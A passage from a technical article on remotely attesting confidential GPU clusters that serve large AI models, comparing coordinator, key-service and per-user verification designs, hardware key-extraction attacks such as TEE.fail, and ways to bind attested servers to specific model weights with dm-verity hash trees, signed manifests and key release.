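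Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. That rules out tensor parallelism, so their format would suit eight GPUs that each run a small model but not eight that share a large one. The format also covers only one VM. With either Intel's token or this format, the hospital would receive four separate results for four servers.

### Who checks the other servers?

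The hospital could check every server itself. It would need to trust only the chip makers, the VMs' measured software and its own verifier, and it would see every device's identity and firmware. But every user would have to do the same work. If 1,000 users each checked 36 reports, they would make 36,000 checks, and each user would need reference values for every part. The operator may also object to showing customers the layout of its cluster.

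Even then, the servers would have to recognise each other, because the hospital connects to one of them and the others receive the hospital's data indirectly. If each of the four servers checked the other three, they would make 12 checks, and the 18 trays of an NVL72 rack would need 306 to do the same.

A *coordinator* is a program in a confidential VM that attests the other servers and reports the result to users, so those servers need to be checked only once. If it runs on one of the four servers, it checks 35 reports, three from the other CPUs and 32 from the GPUs. Each user then checks only the report about the coordinator's own VM. For 1,000 users, that makes 1,035 checks.

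Birkholz and colleagues describe the principle behind this design. A relying party can attest a verifier and then accept that verifier's results about other machines. The hospital has to trust the coordinator's code and its policy (the rules and reference values it applies). If the operator could change the policy after launch, even an unmodified coordinator would approve any server the operator chose. The VM's measurement should therefore cover the policy too.

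*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that comes close to this design. Omega runs AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. A measured orchestrator inside a confidential VM checks the agents, models and other components, and combines their hashes into one attested identity. Omega shows that a program can perform the coordinator's role on AMD CPUs and H100 GPUs. But it keeps its agents in a single VM, so it doesn't test attestation between servers.

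A *key service* outside the cluster checks all 36 reports and gives a shared private key only to servers that pass. It also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, and users connect only to a server that can prove it has the private key. Kostal and colleagues' draft supports the delivery step. The VM's evidence includes a temporary public key, which the service uses to encrypt the secret. Kostal and colleagues expect that a VM with even one failed GPU will get no secret. A service could also require each server to load particular weights.

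The hospital, an auditor or the model's developer could run the key service. If the operator runs it, the service needs its own confidential VM, and users have to attest that VM. Otherwise, users see only a certificate showing that the servers passed attestation at some point. The service cannot take back a key it has released, so it can exclude a server only by changing the key for all the others.

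| Design | What users trust, besides the chip makers and the VMs' measured software | What users see | Report checks for 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users check every server | Their own verifier | Every device and its firmware | 36,000 |
| Coordinator | The coordinator's code and policy | One report, with a hash that identifies the cluster | 1,035 |
| Key service | Whoever runs the service, or its measured code | A certificate for the cluster's key | 36, or 1,036 if users attest the service |

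### An example with four servers

The coordinator design can combine the 36 reports into one claim. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and the operator puts 15 on each of four servers, A to D. The coordinator runs in A's VM.

1. The hospital sends a nonce to A, and A forwards it to B, C and D.
2. Each VM creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. It hashes the hospital's nonce together with its own public key, and uses the 32-byte result as the nonce for its eight GPUs. A GPU report made for B's key is therefore useless to C.
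3. B, C and D each obtain a CPU report that contains a hash of the hospital's nonce, the VM's public key and its eight GPU reports. They send everything to A.
4. The coordinator checks the three CPU reports and all 32 GPU reports. It also confirms that the GPUs have 32 different identifiers, that the VMs run on different CPUs, and that the servers cover layers 1 to 60 without a gap.
5. It writes a membership list and hashes it.
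6. It picks a random secret and encrypts a copy with each listed public key. B, C and D receive the secret and the list. Each VM hashes the list itself, then derives a session key from the secret and the hash together.
7. A obtains its own CPU report, which contains a hash of the hospital's nonce, A's public key and the list's hash. The hospital checks this report and opens a connection that only the holder of A's private key can complete.

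The membership list might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Server | Role | VM's public key | Hash of its evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coordinator, layers 1–15 | a41f | 09c2 |
| B | Layers 16–30 | 7d03 | e6b8 |
| C | Layers 31–45 | 52ce | 4f71 |
| D | Layers 46–60 | b890 | 13da |

Suppose this list's hash is 5be8. If the operator gives D an altered list in which an unapproved server X replaces C, D calculates a different hash, such as 91d4, and derives a different session key. D then rejects the other servers' messages because their authentication tags don't match. X can't join either, because the coordinator never encrypted the secret with X's public key. The four servers can exchange data only if they all have the same list.

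The hospital connects to A, whose measured software sends work only to servers with the session key. The hospital can therefore check one report to learn which 36 devices can handle its prompt. This works only if the measured software in all four VMs collects the evidence without falsifying it and never reveals the keys.

When another customer connects, A obtains a new CPU report with that customer's nonce and the same list hash. This report is fresh, but the evidence behind the list dates from the hospital's challenge. The coordinator should therefore re-attest the members regularly and tell customers when it last did so.

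The GPU nonces in step 2 would not comply with Sun and colleagues' draft, which requires every device's evidence to contain the verifier's original nonce. A small change to the draft would allow a device's nonce to also identify the VM.

### Replacing a failed server

Suppose C breaks down and the operator replaces it with a new server, E:

1. The coordinator sends E a new nonce. E creates a key pair and returns eight GPU reports and one CPU report, so the coordinator checks nine reports instead of 35.
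2. The coordinator replaces C's row in the list, which changes the hash.
3. It picks a new secret and distributes it to B, D and E with the new list. All four servers derive a new session key.
4. A obtains a new CPU report for each connected user, who checks it before sending more data.
5. The servers process any unfinished conversations again, because C's part of the KV cache is gone.

The coordinator has to change the secret as well as the list. C had the old secret, and the operator could easily give it the new list. If the coordinator reused the secret, a repaired C could derive the new session key.

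B and D may not need to produce new evidence. Their private keys exist only in the memory of their running VMs, so a VM that can still use its key has not restarted since the last check. This doesn't rule out an attack on the running software. Similarly, Omega (Bodea et al.) measures only the components that can change and reuses earlier measurements of the platform.

Kostal and colleagues are stricter about changes inside a VM. They assume that its GPUs stay the same throughout its life and require full re-attestation after any change. If the operator replaced one GPU in B, B would have to produce all nine of its reports again. Losing A would be worse, because a new coordinator would have to check the whole cluster and every user would have to reconnect.

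The other designs divide this work differently. If users check every server themselves, 1,000 users make 9,000 checks of E's reports. A key service makes only nine checks and then changes the shared key. Users might notice only a new certificate, which is convenient, but the certificate does not show them that the cluster has changed.

### Testing the designs against relay and substitution

| What the operator tries | Users check every server | Coordinator | Key service |
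|---|---|---|---|
| Attest a good server but send the work to another | Fails only if the servers reject keys that the user has not checked | Fails, because the other server lacks the session key | Fails, because the other server lacks the shared key |
| Count one server or GPU twice | Fails if users compare identifiers | Fails if the coordinator compares them | Fails if the service compares them |
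| Leave part of the cluster off the list | Users need to know which servers the model requires | The coordinator finds a gap in the layers | The service needs to know which servers the model requires |
| Bring back a server that someone removed | Fails if the other servers reject its old key | Fails after the coordinator changes the secret | Works until the service changes the shared key |
| Substitute evidence from a GPU elsewhere | Depends on the VM's software | Depends on the VM's software | Depends on the VM's software |

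GPU substitution is the hardest to stop. If one of D's GPUs has outdated firmware, the operator can relay the challenge meant for it to a good GPU in a spare server. Including D's public key in the nonce doesn't help, because the spare GPU will sign any nonce it receives, and the coordinator can't tell that the report came from a GPU outside D.

D's own software is better able to detect this because its driver has an encrypted session with each GPU. If the software accepts evidence only from the GPU at the other end of that session, it rejects the spare GPU's report. The operator could instead forward the entire session to the spare GPU, but then the spare GPU would also receive the data and do the work, so the evidence would be accurate about everything except the GPU's location.

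On Hopper, the topology check can also reveal a substituted GPU. With Sun and colleagues' format, a verifier can detect one if it has a trusted list of which GPU belongs in which server, but the format still doesn't prove that the GPU is physically there.

### When a CPU's signing key leaks

All three designs assume that only a genuine CPU can sign a CPU report. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server can break this assumption. Their attack, TEE.fail, records encrypted memory traffic with a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000. The researchers extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems, including, in some cases, attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status".

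Researchers also used extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing and ran AI workloads without any TEE protection. A user relies on the CPU's report to know what software controls the GPUs, so a forged CPU report undermines the GPU evidence even if the GPUs' own keys are safe.

The weakness is in how the CPUs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext, so an observer can learn from repetitions without the key. A related attack from 2025, Battering RAM, exploits the same property. An earlier Intel technology for consumer computers was resistant because it varied the encryption with every write. Intel and AMD would have to change the encryption hardware in their CPUs to fix the problem, so a firmware update can't restore trust in existing servers.

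Neither company plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. NVIDIA's design goals exclude sophisticated physical attacks, but an attack using equipment that costs under $1,000 probably doesn't count as sophisticated.

Guarded data centres offer some protection because an attacker has to install the device on the machine. But an extracted key works anywhere, so an operator could buy a server, extract its key in a workshop, and use it to sign false reports for a different machine inside a guarded building. A verifier therefore needs to know which CPUs are in guarded buildings as well as whether their signatures are valid.

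*TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines to reduce this risk. If a trusted cloud company listed the CPUs in its buildings, a verifier could reject all others. This would help the hospital if the operator rents its servers from that company. If the operator owns the data centre, its endorsement adds little, since the operator is the suspected attacker.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the seed for the key that signs attestation reports on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. Guards can't prevent this attack, but a verifier can refuse reports from Milan processors.

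### What one forged member can do

Suppose the operator has extracted a key from one CPU and uses it to forge D's report. The report shows the approved software, while D runs software the operator controls. The coordinator accepts D and sends it the secret.

The operator can now derive the session key and read everything that passes between the four servers. If each pair of servers had its own key, the operator could read only the traffic to and from D. Separate keys would make little difference in a pipeline, where every conversation passes through D. They would help more if each server held a complete copy of the model. D would then expose only the conversations it handles, about a quarter of the total if the coordinator distributes them evenly.

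A key service has a similar weakness, because D would receive the private key that all the servers share. If users encrypt their prompts directly with the matching public key, the operator can read every prompt, including any it recorded before D joined. Users can protect the recorded prompts by agreeing on a fresh key for each connection through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which the server uses the shared key only to prove its identity. D could still pose as any other server in new connections.

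Claims about outputs fail just as broadly in a pipeline. D runs the last 15 layers, so the operator can replace them with a 4-bit version or choose the next token directly. A, B and C would still run the genuine weights, but the claim that the audited model produced the answer would be false for every user.

If each server held a complete copy of the model, only D's answers would be suspect. Each server could sign its replies with its key on the membership list. If someone later exposed D, the hospital could then identify and discard D's answers instead of having to doubt every answer.

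The operator can do the most damage by forging the coordinator. Users see only A's report and the list's hash, so a forged A could invent B, C and D. Users who check every server are harder to fool completely, because each extracted key belongs to one CPU and the operator would need four keys to invent four servers with different identities. The hospital can keep using a coordinator and still get some of this protection by occasionally asking for the full list and the original reports. An operator with only one extracted key could not supply genuine CPU signatures for the three invented servers.

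A false output is sometimes easier to deal with than a leak, because an auditor can run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. A leaked prompt may leave no trace, and nobody can make it secret again. But an extracted key also lets the operator forge evidence about the past, such as a report linking last year's answers to the audited model. A regulator who relies on old reports therefore needs an independent record of when they arrived.

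## Tying the attested cluster to a specific set of weights

The hospital can learn from the coordinator's claim which machines can handle its prompt and which software they started with, but not which weights that software loaded. Neither the GPU reports nor the CPU's launch measurements cover the weights, so an operator could load a cheaper model onto all 32 attested GPUs without invalidating any report.

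The solution is to measure something small at launch that determines what the VM can load later. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes measuring the expected hash of the weights together with the code that will check the weights against it. The hash is 32 bytes even if the model is a terabyte.

### A hash in the VM image

In the simplest version, the VM's image contains a startup script with a hash for every weight file. The script hashes the files on disk and starts the serving software only if all hashes match. The CPU's launch measurement covers the script, so an operator who changed a hash would also change the measurement.

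Operators could in principle put the weights in the image. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, the documentation of a blockchain-based network for running AI models, rules this out because models are too large for Intel TDX's measurements. Tinfoil argues that it is easier to maintain one image and attach the weights separately, because most of an image is the same for every model.

The script reads each whole file to hash it, and the serving software later reads the file again to load it. The operator controls the disk and could swap the file between the two reads. The script could avoid this by copying the weights into the VM's private memory and loading them from there, but a 1 TB model would then need 1 TB of private memory.

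### A disk that the kernel checks on every read

Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap closes this gap by checking the weights as the serving software reads them:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image.
2. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single *root hash* remains. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree.
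3. The operator puts the root hash in the VM's configuration, which the CPU's launch measurement covers.
4. Whenever the serving software reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the software gets an error instead of the data.

The tree stays small because 128 hashes fit in one block. A 1 TB model has about 244 million blocks, and the four levels of hashes above them take up 1.9 million blocks, 14,902 blocks, 117 blocks and one block. The kernel therefore needs at most four blocks of hashes to check any block of the model. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the disk, which Tinfoil also found in its tests.

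The serving software needs no changes. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files since 2013.

The method works only if the CPU's measurement covers the root hash, because dm-verity would enforce a cheaper model's root hash just as strictly. In Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the kernel's start command contains the hash of a configuration file, which in turn contains the root hash. The CPU measures the command, so an operator can't change the file unnoticed.

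Tinfoil says the root hash of a public model depends only on the model's Hugging Face version and a numbered packing format, so anyone can rebuild the disk image and check the hash. An ordinary hash of the downloaded files would not match, because the root hash also covers how the files are arranged on the disk.

If the weights are secret, the root hash shows users only whether the model is the same as before. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that an auditing program in a confidential VM test the secret weights on a benchmark, such as one that measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. A certificate then links the weights' hash to the score. Users who see that hash in a server's evidence know how the model scored without seeing its weights.

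### A signed manifest and a measured loader

With a fixed root hash in the image, every new model changes the VM's measurement. An operator who updates models often may prefer to put the model publisher's public key in the image instead. The publisher signs a weight manifest, which lists a hash for each file or block. A measured loader program checks the signature and then compares the weights with the manifest.

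*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) implements the signing and checking parts of such a system. Its manifest can include a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. It hashes the weights after they arrive in GPU memory, so an attacker has no second read from disk to exploit.

A valid signature shows that the publisher approved the weights, but the publisher may have signed many models, and the operator could load an older or smaller one. The loader must therefore also record which weights it loaded. In *Attestable Audit*, the measured server includes the weights' hash in its evidence, for instance in the CPU report's field for data supplied by the VM. Users can trust the hash if they have checked the server's code.

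*Sentry* alone would not convince the hospital, because Gan and Ghodsi assume that the computer checking the weights is secure. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose combining GPU hashing with Intel's hardware attestation. They have built the hashing, but they list attestation as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect.

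### What a released key proves

Publishers of secret weights can rely on key release, in which only VMs that pass attestation get the decryption key. Red Hat describes the steps with Trustee, the service that NVIDIA's container design also uses:

1. The VM asks for the key, and Trustee sends a challenge.
2. An agent in the VM returns evidence from the CPU and the GPU.
3. Trustee checks the CPU evidence and sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service.
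4. Trustee applies its attestation policies to the results and issues a token.
5. A separate policy determines whether a VM with that token may have the key.

This gives the publisher good reason to believe that only approved software can decrypt the weights. The design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also keeps unencrypted weights and keys from the hardware's operator. But according to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the model provider controls the VM's image. If the hospital buys its answers from that provider, it needs protection from the provider, which chose the software.

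Key release shows who could decrypt the weights, but not which weights the VM loaded. If the approved software can also load unencrypted models from another disk, the operator could obtain the key and then serve a cheaper model instead of the audited one. The publisher would see only a normal key request.

In a sample token from Red Hat's guide, the CPU's overall status is "affirming", but the entries for the file system and for sourced data are 0. Red Hat counts only values from 2 to 31 as affirmed, so the token provides no assurance about any weight files.

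A publisher can combine encryption with a root hash. Tinfoil says that customers who want to hide their weights even from Tinfoil can encrypt the disk themselves with a separate Linux tool and give the key only to the attested VM. The publisher then knows who can read the weights, and because the root hash still identifies them, users know that they haven't changed.

| Method | What it establishes | Who can rely on it | Main weakness |
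|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes in the VM image | The expected files were on the disk at startup | Anyone with reference values for the image | The operator may swap files after the check |
| Read-only disk with a root hash | Every block read from that disk matches the root hash | Anyone with reference values for the image and the root hash | Each new model changes the measurement |
| Signed manifest and measured loader | The publisher approved the weights | Anyone who trusts the loader's code and the publisher's key | Other models may have valid signatures too |
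| Key release | Only approved software could decrypt the weights | Whoever controls the key, usually the publisher | It doesn't show which weights the VM loaded |

For the hospital, the read-only disk is the strongest of the four options because it doesn't require the publisher's cooperation or a second copy of the weights in memory.

### One checkpoint, many slices

An auditor hashes one checkpoint, the set of files that contains the whole model. In a cluster, each GPU holds only a slice of the model, so the hospital needs to know that all the slices come from that checkpoint and together make up the whole model.

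Suppose the checkpoint is a single matrix with the rows (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8) and (9, 1). A GPU in server A gets the first two rows and a GPU in server B gets the last two. For a toy hash of two numbers, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The auditor builds the tree like this:

- The four rows have the hashes 37, 57, 77 and 34.
- The hashes 37 and 57 combine to 10, and 77 and 34 combine to 69.
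- The hashes 10 and 69 combine to 13, which is the root hash.

Server A reads its own two rows and calculates 10. The operator supplies the other half's hash, 69, and A combines it with 10 to get 13, which matches the auditor's value. A doesn't have to read B's rows. If the operator changes A's second row to (5, 5), A calculates 50 for that row, 61 for its half and 66 for the root, and rejects the weights. With this toy hash, the operator could find a false value to replace 69 and make the root match, but this is infeasible with a real hash function.

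With the tree, each of four servers can check its quarter of a 1 TB file by reading only its own 250 GB and a few extra hashes. If the auditor published only one hash of the whole file, each server would have to read all 1 TB to check it.

Genuine slices don't necessarily form a complete model. B could load row 2 instead of row 3, and the row would still pass the check because it belongs to the checkpoint. Each loader must therefore report the positions of the blocks it loaded as well as the root hash. The coordinator sorts the reported ranges and checks that the first starts at block 1, that each later range starts right after the previous one ends, and that the last ends at the final block. Rows 1–2 and 3–4 pass. Rows 1–2 and 4 fail because row 3 is missing, and rows 1–2 and 2–4 fail because row 2 is included twice.

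Some layouts repeat weights on purpose, as data-parallel attention does with the attention weights. The coordinator then needs a measured plan that specifies how many copies of each block should exist and where they belong.

The *lattice hash* in *Sentry* is another way to check coverage: it hashes each block together with its position and adds up the results. Suppose the four rows now have the hashes 12, 45, 80 and 31. If we keep only the last two digits of each sum, the total is 68. A's rows add up to 57 and B's to 11, which also gives 68. If B loaded row 2 in place of row 3, its sum would be 76 and the total would be 33 instead of 68.

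Gan and Ghodsi use this property only on one GPU, to add up layers in any order. Their 64-byte sum may be too short for checking a cluster, because an attacker who can choose many blocks has far more ways to reach a given sum than to forge an ordinary hash of the same length. A hash tree with an explicit check of the ranges is safer.

Once the ranges pass, the coordinator can add the root hash and each server's range to the cluster's membership list. Server A's CPU report already includes the hash of that list, so the hospital can check the model and the machines together.

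### Changes between the file and the GPU

A serving engine often changes the weights as it loads them onto the GPU. It may split a matrix by columns, join several matrices so that the GPU can process them in one operation, reorder the numbers to suit the hardware, or quantise them. After any of these changes, hashes of the data in the GPU no longer match the auditor's hashes.

In the toy matrix, a split by columns gives one GPU (3, 5, 7, 9) and the other (4, 6, 8, 1). The tree has no hash for either column, so each server has to read and check all four rows, then discard half of the numbers.

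Quantisation is harder to check because it changes the numbers themselves. If the engine rounds every number to the nearest multiple of 3, the row (3, 4) becomes (3, 3), and its hash changes from 37 to 30. Nobody can tell from the hash alone whether the new row came from rounding the original row or from a different model.

The loader can solve this by checking the original blocks before changing them inside the confidential VM. Nobody outside the VM can compare the result with the auditor's hashes, so users must rely on the loader's code for every step. The CPU's measurement must cover that code and its settings, including the number of bits, the rounding rule and the way the weights are split. Some quantisation methods also adjust the weights using sample text, so the measurement would have to cover that text too.

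The alternative is to hash the finished version. The publisher quantises the model, the auditor tests and hashes the result, and the loader copies it without further rounding. This adds work because, as Spoczynski and Melara point out, every fine-tuned or quantised version needs new measurements and a new signature.

For quantised models, the extra work is worthwhile because the auditor can then test the version that people will use. Splitting and reordering leave the values unchanged, so a measured loader can do both. If the root hash depended on how the weights were split, the same model would need one hash for four GPUs and another for eight. Neither approach detects changes to the weights after loading.

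### How long a terabyte takes

If one server splits a 1 TB model evenly across eight GPUs, each GPU receives 125 GB of weights over encrypted PCIe. Asad and Grunseid report encrypted PCIe speeds of about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another. At those speeds, the transfer takes about 12.5 or 36 seconds if all eight GPUs load at once without slowing each other down.

Hashing can take far longer. Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, that is a rate of about 0.25 GB per second, so 1 TB would take about 68 minutes. Spoczynski and Melara also estimate tens of minutes for models of nearly 1 TB.

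Those times are for hashing a file as one sequence, where each step needs the previous step's result. The blocks of a hash tree don't depend on each other, so 64 CPU cores could hash 1 TB in about a minute if each worked at the same rate.

GPUs can be faster still. In Gan and Ghodsi's best result, a GPU was 269 times as fast as a CPU. At a tenth of that speedup, each GPU would hash its 125 GB in 19 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1 TB per second. That is about as fast as the GPUs they describe can read their own memory, so the claim is probably too optimistic.

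The disk is likely to be the slowest part. Tinfoil found that dm-verity increased model loading time by about 80% on fast storage, but did not give the storage's speed. At an assumed 10 GB per second, reading 1 TB takes 100 seconds without dm-verity and 180 with it. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to make dm-verity reads about 35% faster, which would reduce the 180 seconds to about 133.

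| Step for a 1 TB model | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read from disk without checking | 10 GB/s (assumed) | 100 seconds |
| Read from disk with dm-verity | 80% longer | 180 seconds |
| Hash as one sequence on a CPU | 0.25 GB/s | 68 minutes |
| Hash on eight GPUs | 6.6 GB/s per GPU | 19 seconds |
| Load over encrypted PCIe | 10 GB/s per GPU | 12.5 seconds |
| Load over encrypted PCIe, slower figure | 3.5 GB/s per GPU | 36 seconds |

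With dm-verity, startup would take about 180 seconds if the software reads and loads at the same time, and up to 216 seconds if it reads first and then loads. Four servers that each read 250 GB from their own disks could finish reading in 45 seconds.

A confidential VM may also read its disk more slowly than an ordinary one. Bodea and colleagues measured 273,000 small random reads per second in a confidential VM, 28% fewer than in an ordinary VM. Loading a model mostly involves large sequential reads, so the slowdown could be different.

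dm-verity adds this delay only when a server starts, because it has nothing to check once the weights are in GPU memory. Rebuilding the disk image takes an auditor longer. Tinfoil needed 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB of Kimi K2, and at that rate 1 TB would take about 24 minutes.

### What else determines the answer

Two services that load identical weights can still give different answers, because the operator can change several other inputs without changing the checkpoint. The hospital needs measurements of those inputs too.

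The serving code is the most important component to measure, because it could load the audited weights and then pass prompts to another model. The measured configuration should also specify where the engine loads its weights from. Tinfoil's configuration file contains the engine's start command, which includes a path to the weights that contains the root hash.

The engine's settings matter as well. Tinfoil mentions that when traffic is high, some providers may reduce the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account. The hospital's model might then miss the beginning of a long patient record.

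Changing how many GPUs share the model can also affect the answer slightly, because it can change the order of additions, and computers round after each one. Suppose a GPU keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

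A setting can have the less obvious effect of changing which code does the calculation. When Asad and Grunseid turned on an option for recording GPU commands, SGLang switched to different routines for its 4-bit expert layers, though throughput stayed the same. An auditor who wants to reproduce answers exactly would need all the settings and the number of GPUs.

Adapters can change a model much more. An adapter is a small set of weights that the engine adds to the original ones, usually to specialise the model for a task. For example, an adapter could add (2, 0) to (5, 6), the second row of the toy layer's matrix. The layer's result would change from (13, 16) to (17, 16), but the hash of the original weights would stay the same.

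*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and its adapter together at startup. Its later evidence links that hash to the inputs, the system prompt and the output. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator adds to every conversation, must be included because the operator could use a single sentence in it to tell the model to withhold information.

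Omega, Bodea and colleagues' agent system, also produces evidence for each task. After an agent finishes, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with earlier ones of the model and its adapters. This is useful if the hospital later has to show which model produced a particular answer, because evidence from startup shows only what the service could run at the time.

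The request also has to reach the attested servers. Tinfoil handles this with a router that runs in its own confidential VM. The router's code contains a fixed list that links each model name to a public repository of configurations. Before forwarding a prompt, the router checks that the model's server matches a published release from that repository. Tinfoil's other systems can give the router server addresses but can't change the list.

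The router accepts the latest release from the repository, so a new release could contain different weights without changing the router's measurement. A user who checks only the router knows which repository the model came from, but not which version of the weights produced the response. Users can get the release and its expected measurement from the router over the verified connection, then look up the root hash in the published configuration.

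### Which systems attest a model split over several GPUs

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* describes the largest attested deployment among these examples. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, ran GLM-5.1 (about 744 billion parameters) on eight H200s in confidential mode. The aim was to let an outside auditor study a model's internal activations without being able to copy its weights.

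Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% with the auditor's tools. The tools copy out activations at each layer, which requires turning off CUDA graphs. On another model with the graphs off, confidential mode caused a 33.1% slowdown without the tools and 38.3% with them. Most of the extra slowdown therefore came from running without graphs rather than from the tools themselves.

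McCann-Sayles and Verma say that attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but they don't explain how this deployment identified those weights. The deployment ran on Tinfoil's platform, which offers Modelwrap. An audit like this uses different serving code from the public service, so the two have different CPU measurements, but a shared Modelwrap root hash could show that both use the same weights.

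Modelwrap handles models that need several GPUs. The 554 GB Kimi K2 package is too large for three B200s, so it needs at least four. Tinfoil measured how long the packages took to build and load, but didn't report the number of GPUs or servers.

Other systems work on a smaller scale:

| System | What it runs | GPUs | How it identifies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOON | Models that fit on one GPU | One per VM | dm-verity root hash |
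| Red Hat's containers | Customers' own workloads | One confidential GPU per container group | Key release for secrets, with no separate check of weights |
| Omega | AI agents that share a model | H100, in one VM | Measured software hashes the model and adapters |

*OpenPcc* (2026), another research system, combines CPU and GPU attestation with a verifiable log of the software. Its test model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits easily on one H100.

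None of these projects describes a model whose weights are split across several servers. On one server, a single VM can read the whole checkpoint from one verified disk and divide it among eight GPUs. When the weights are split across servers, the VMs also have to agree on the root hash and show that their slices together cover the model. Hash trees and a measured coordinator could do both, but the combination still needs a working demonstration.
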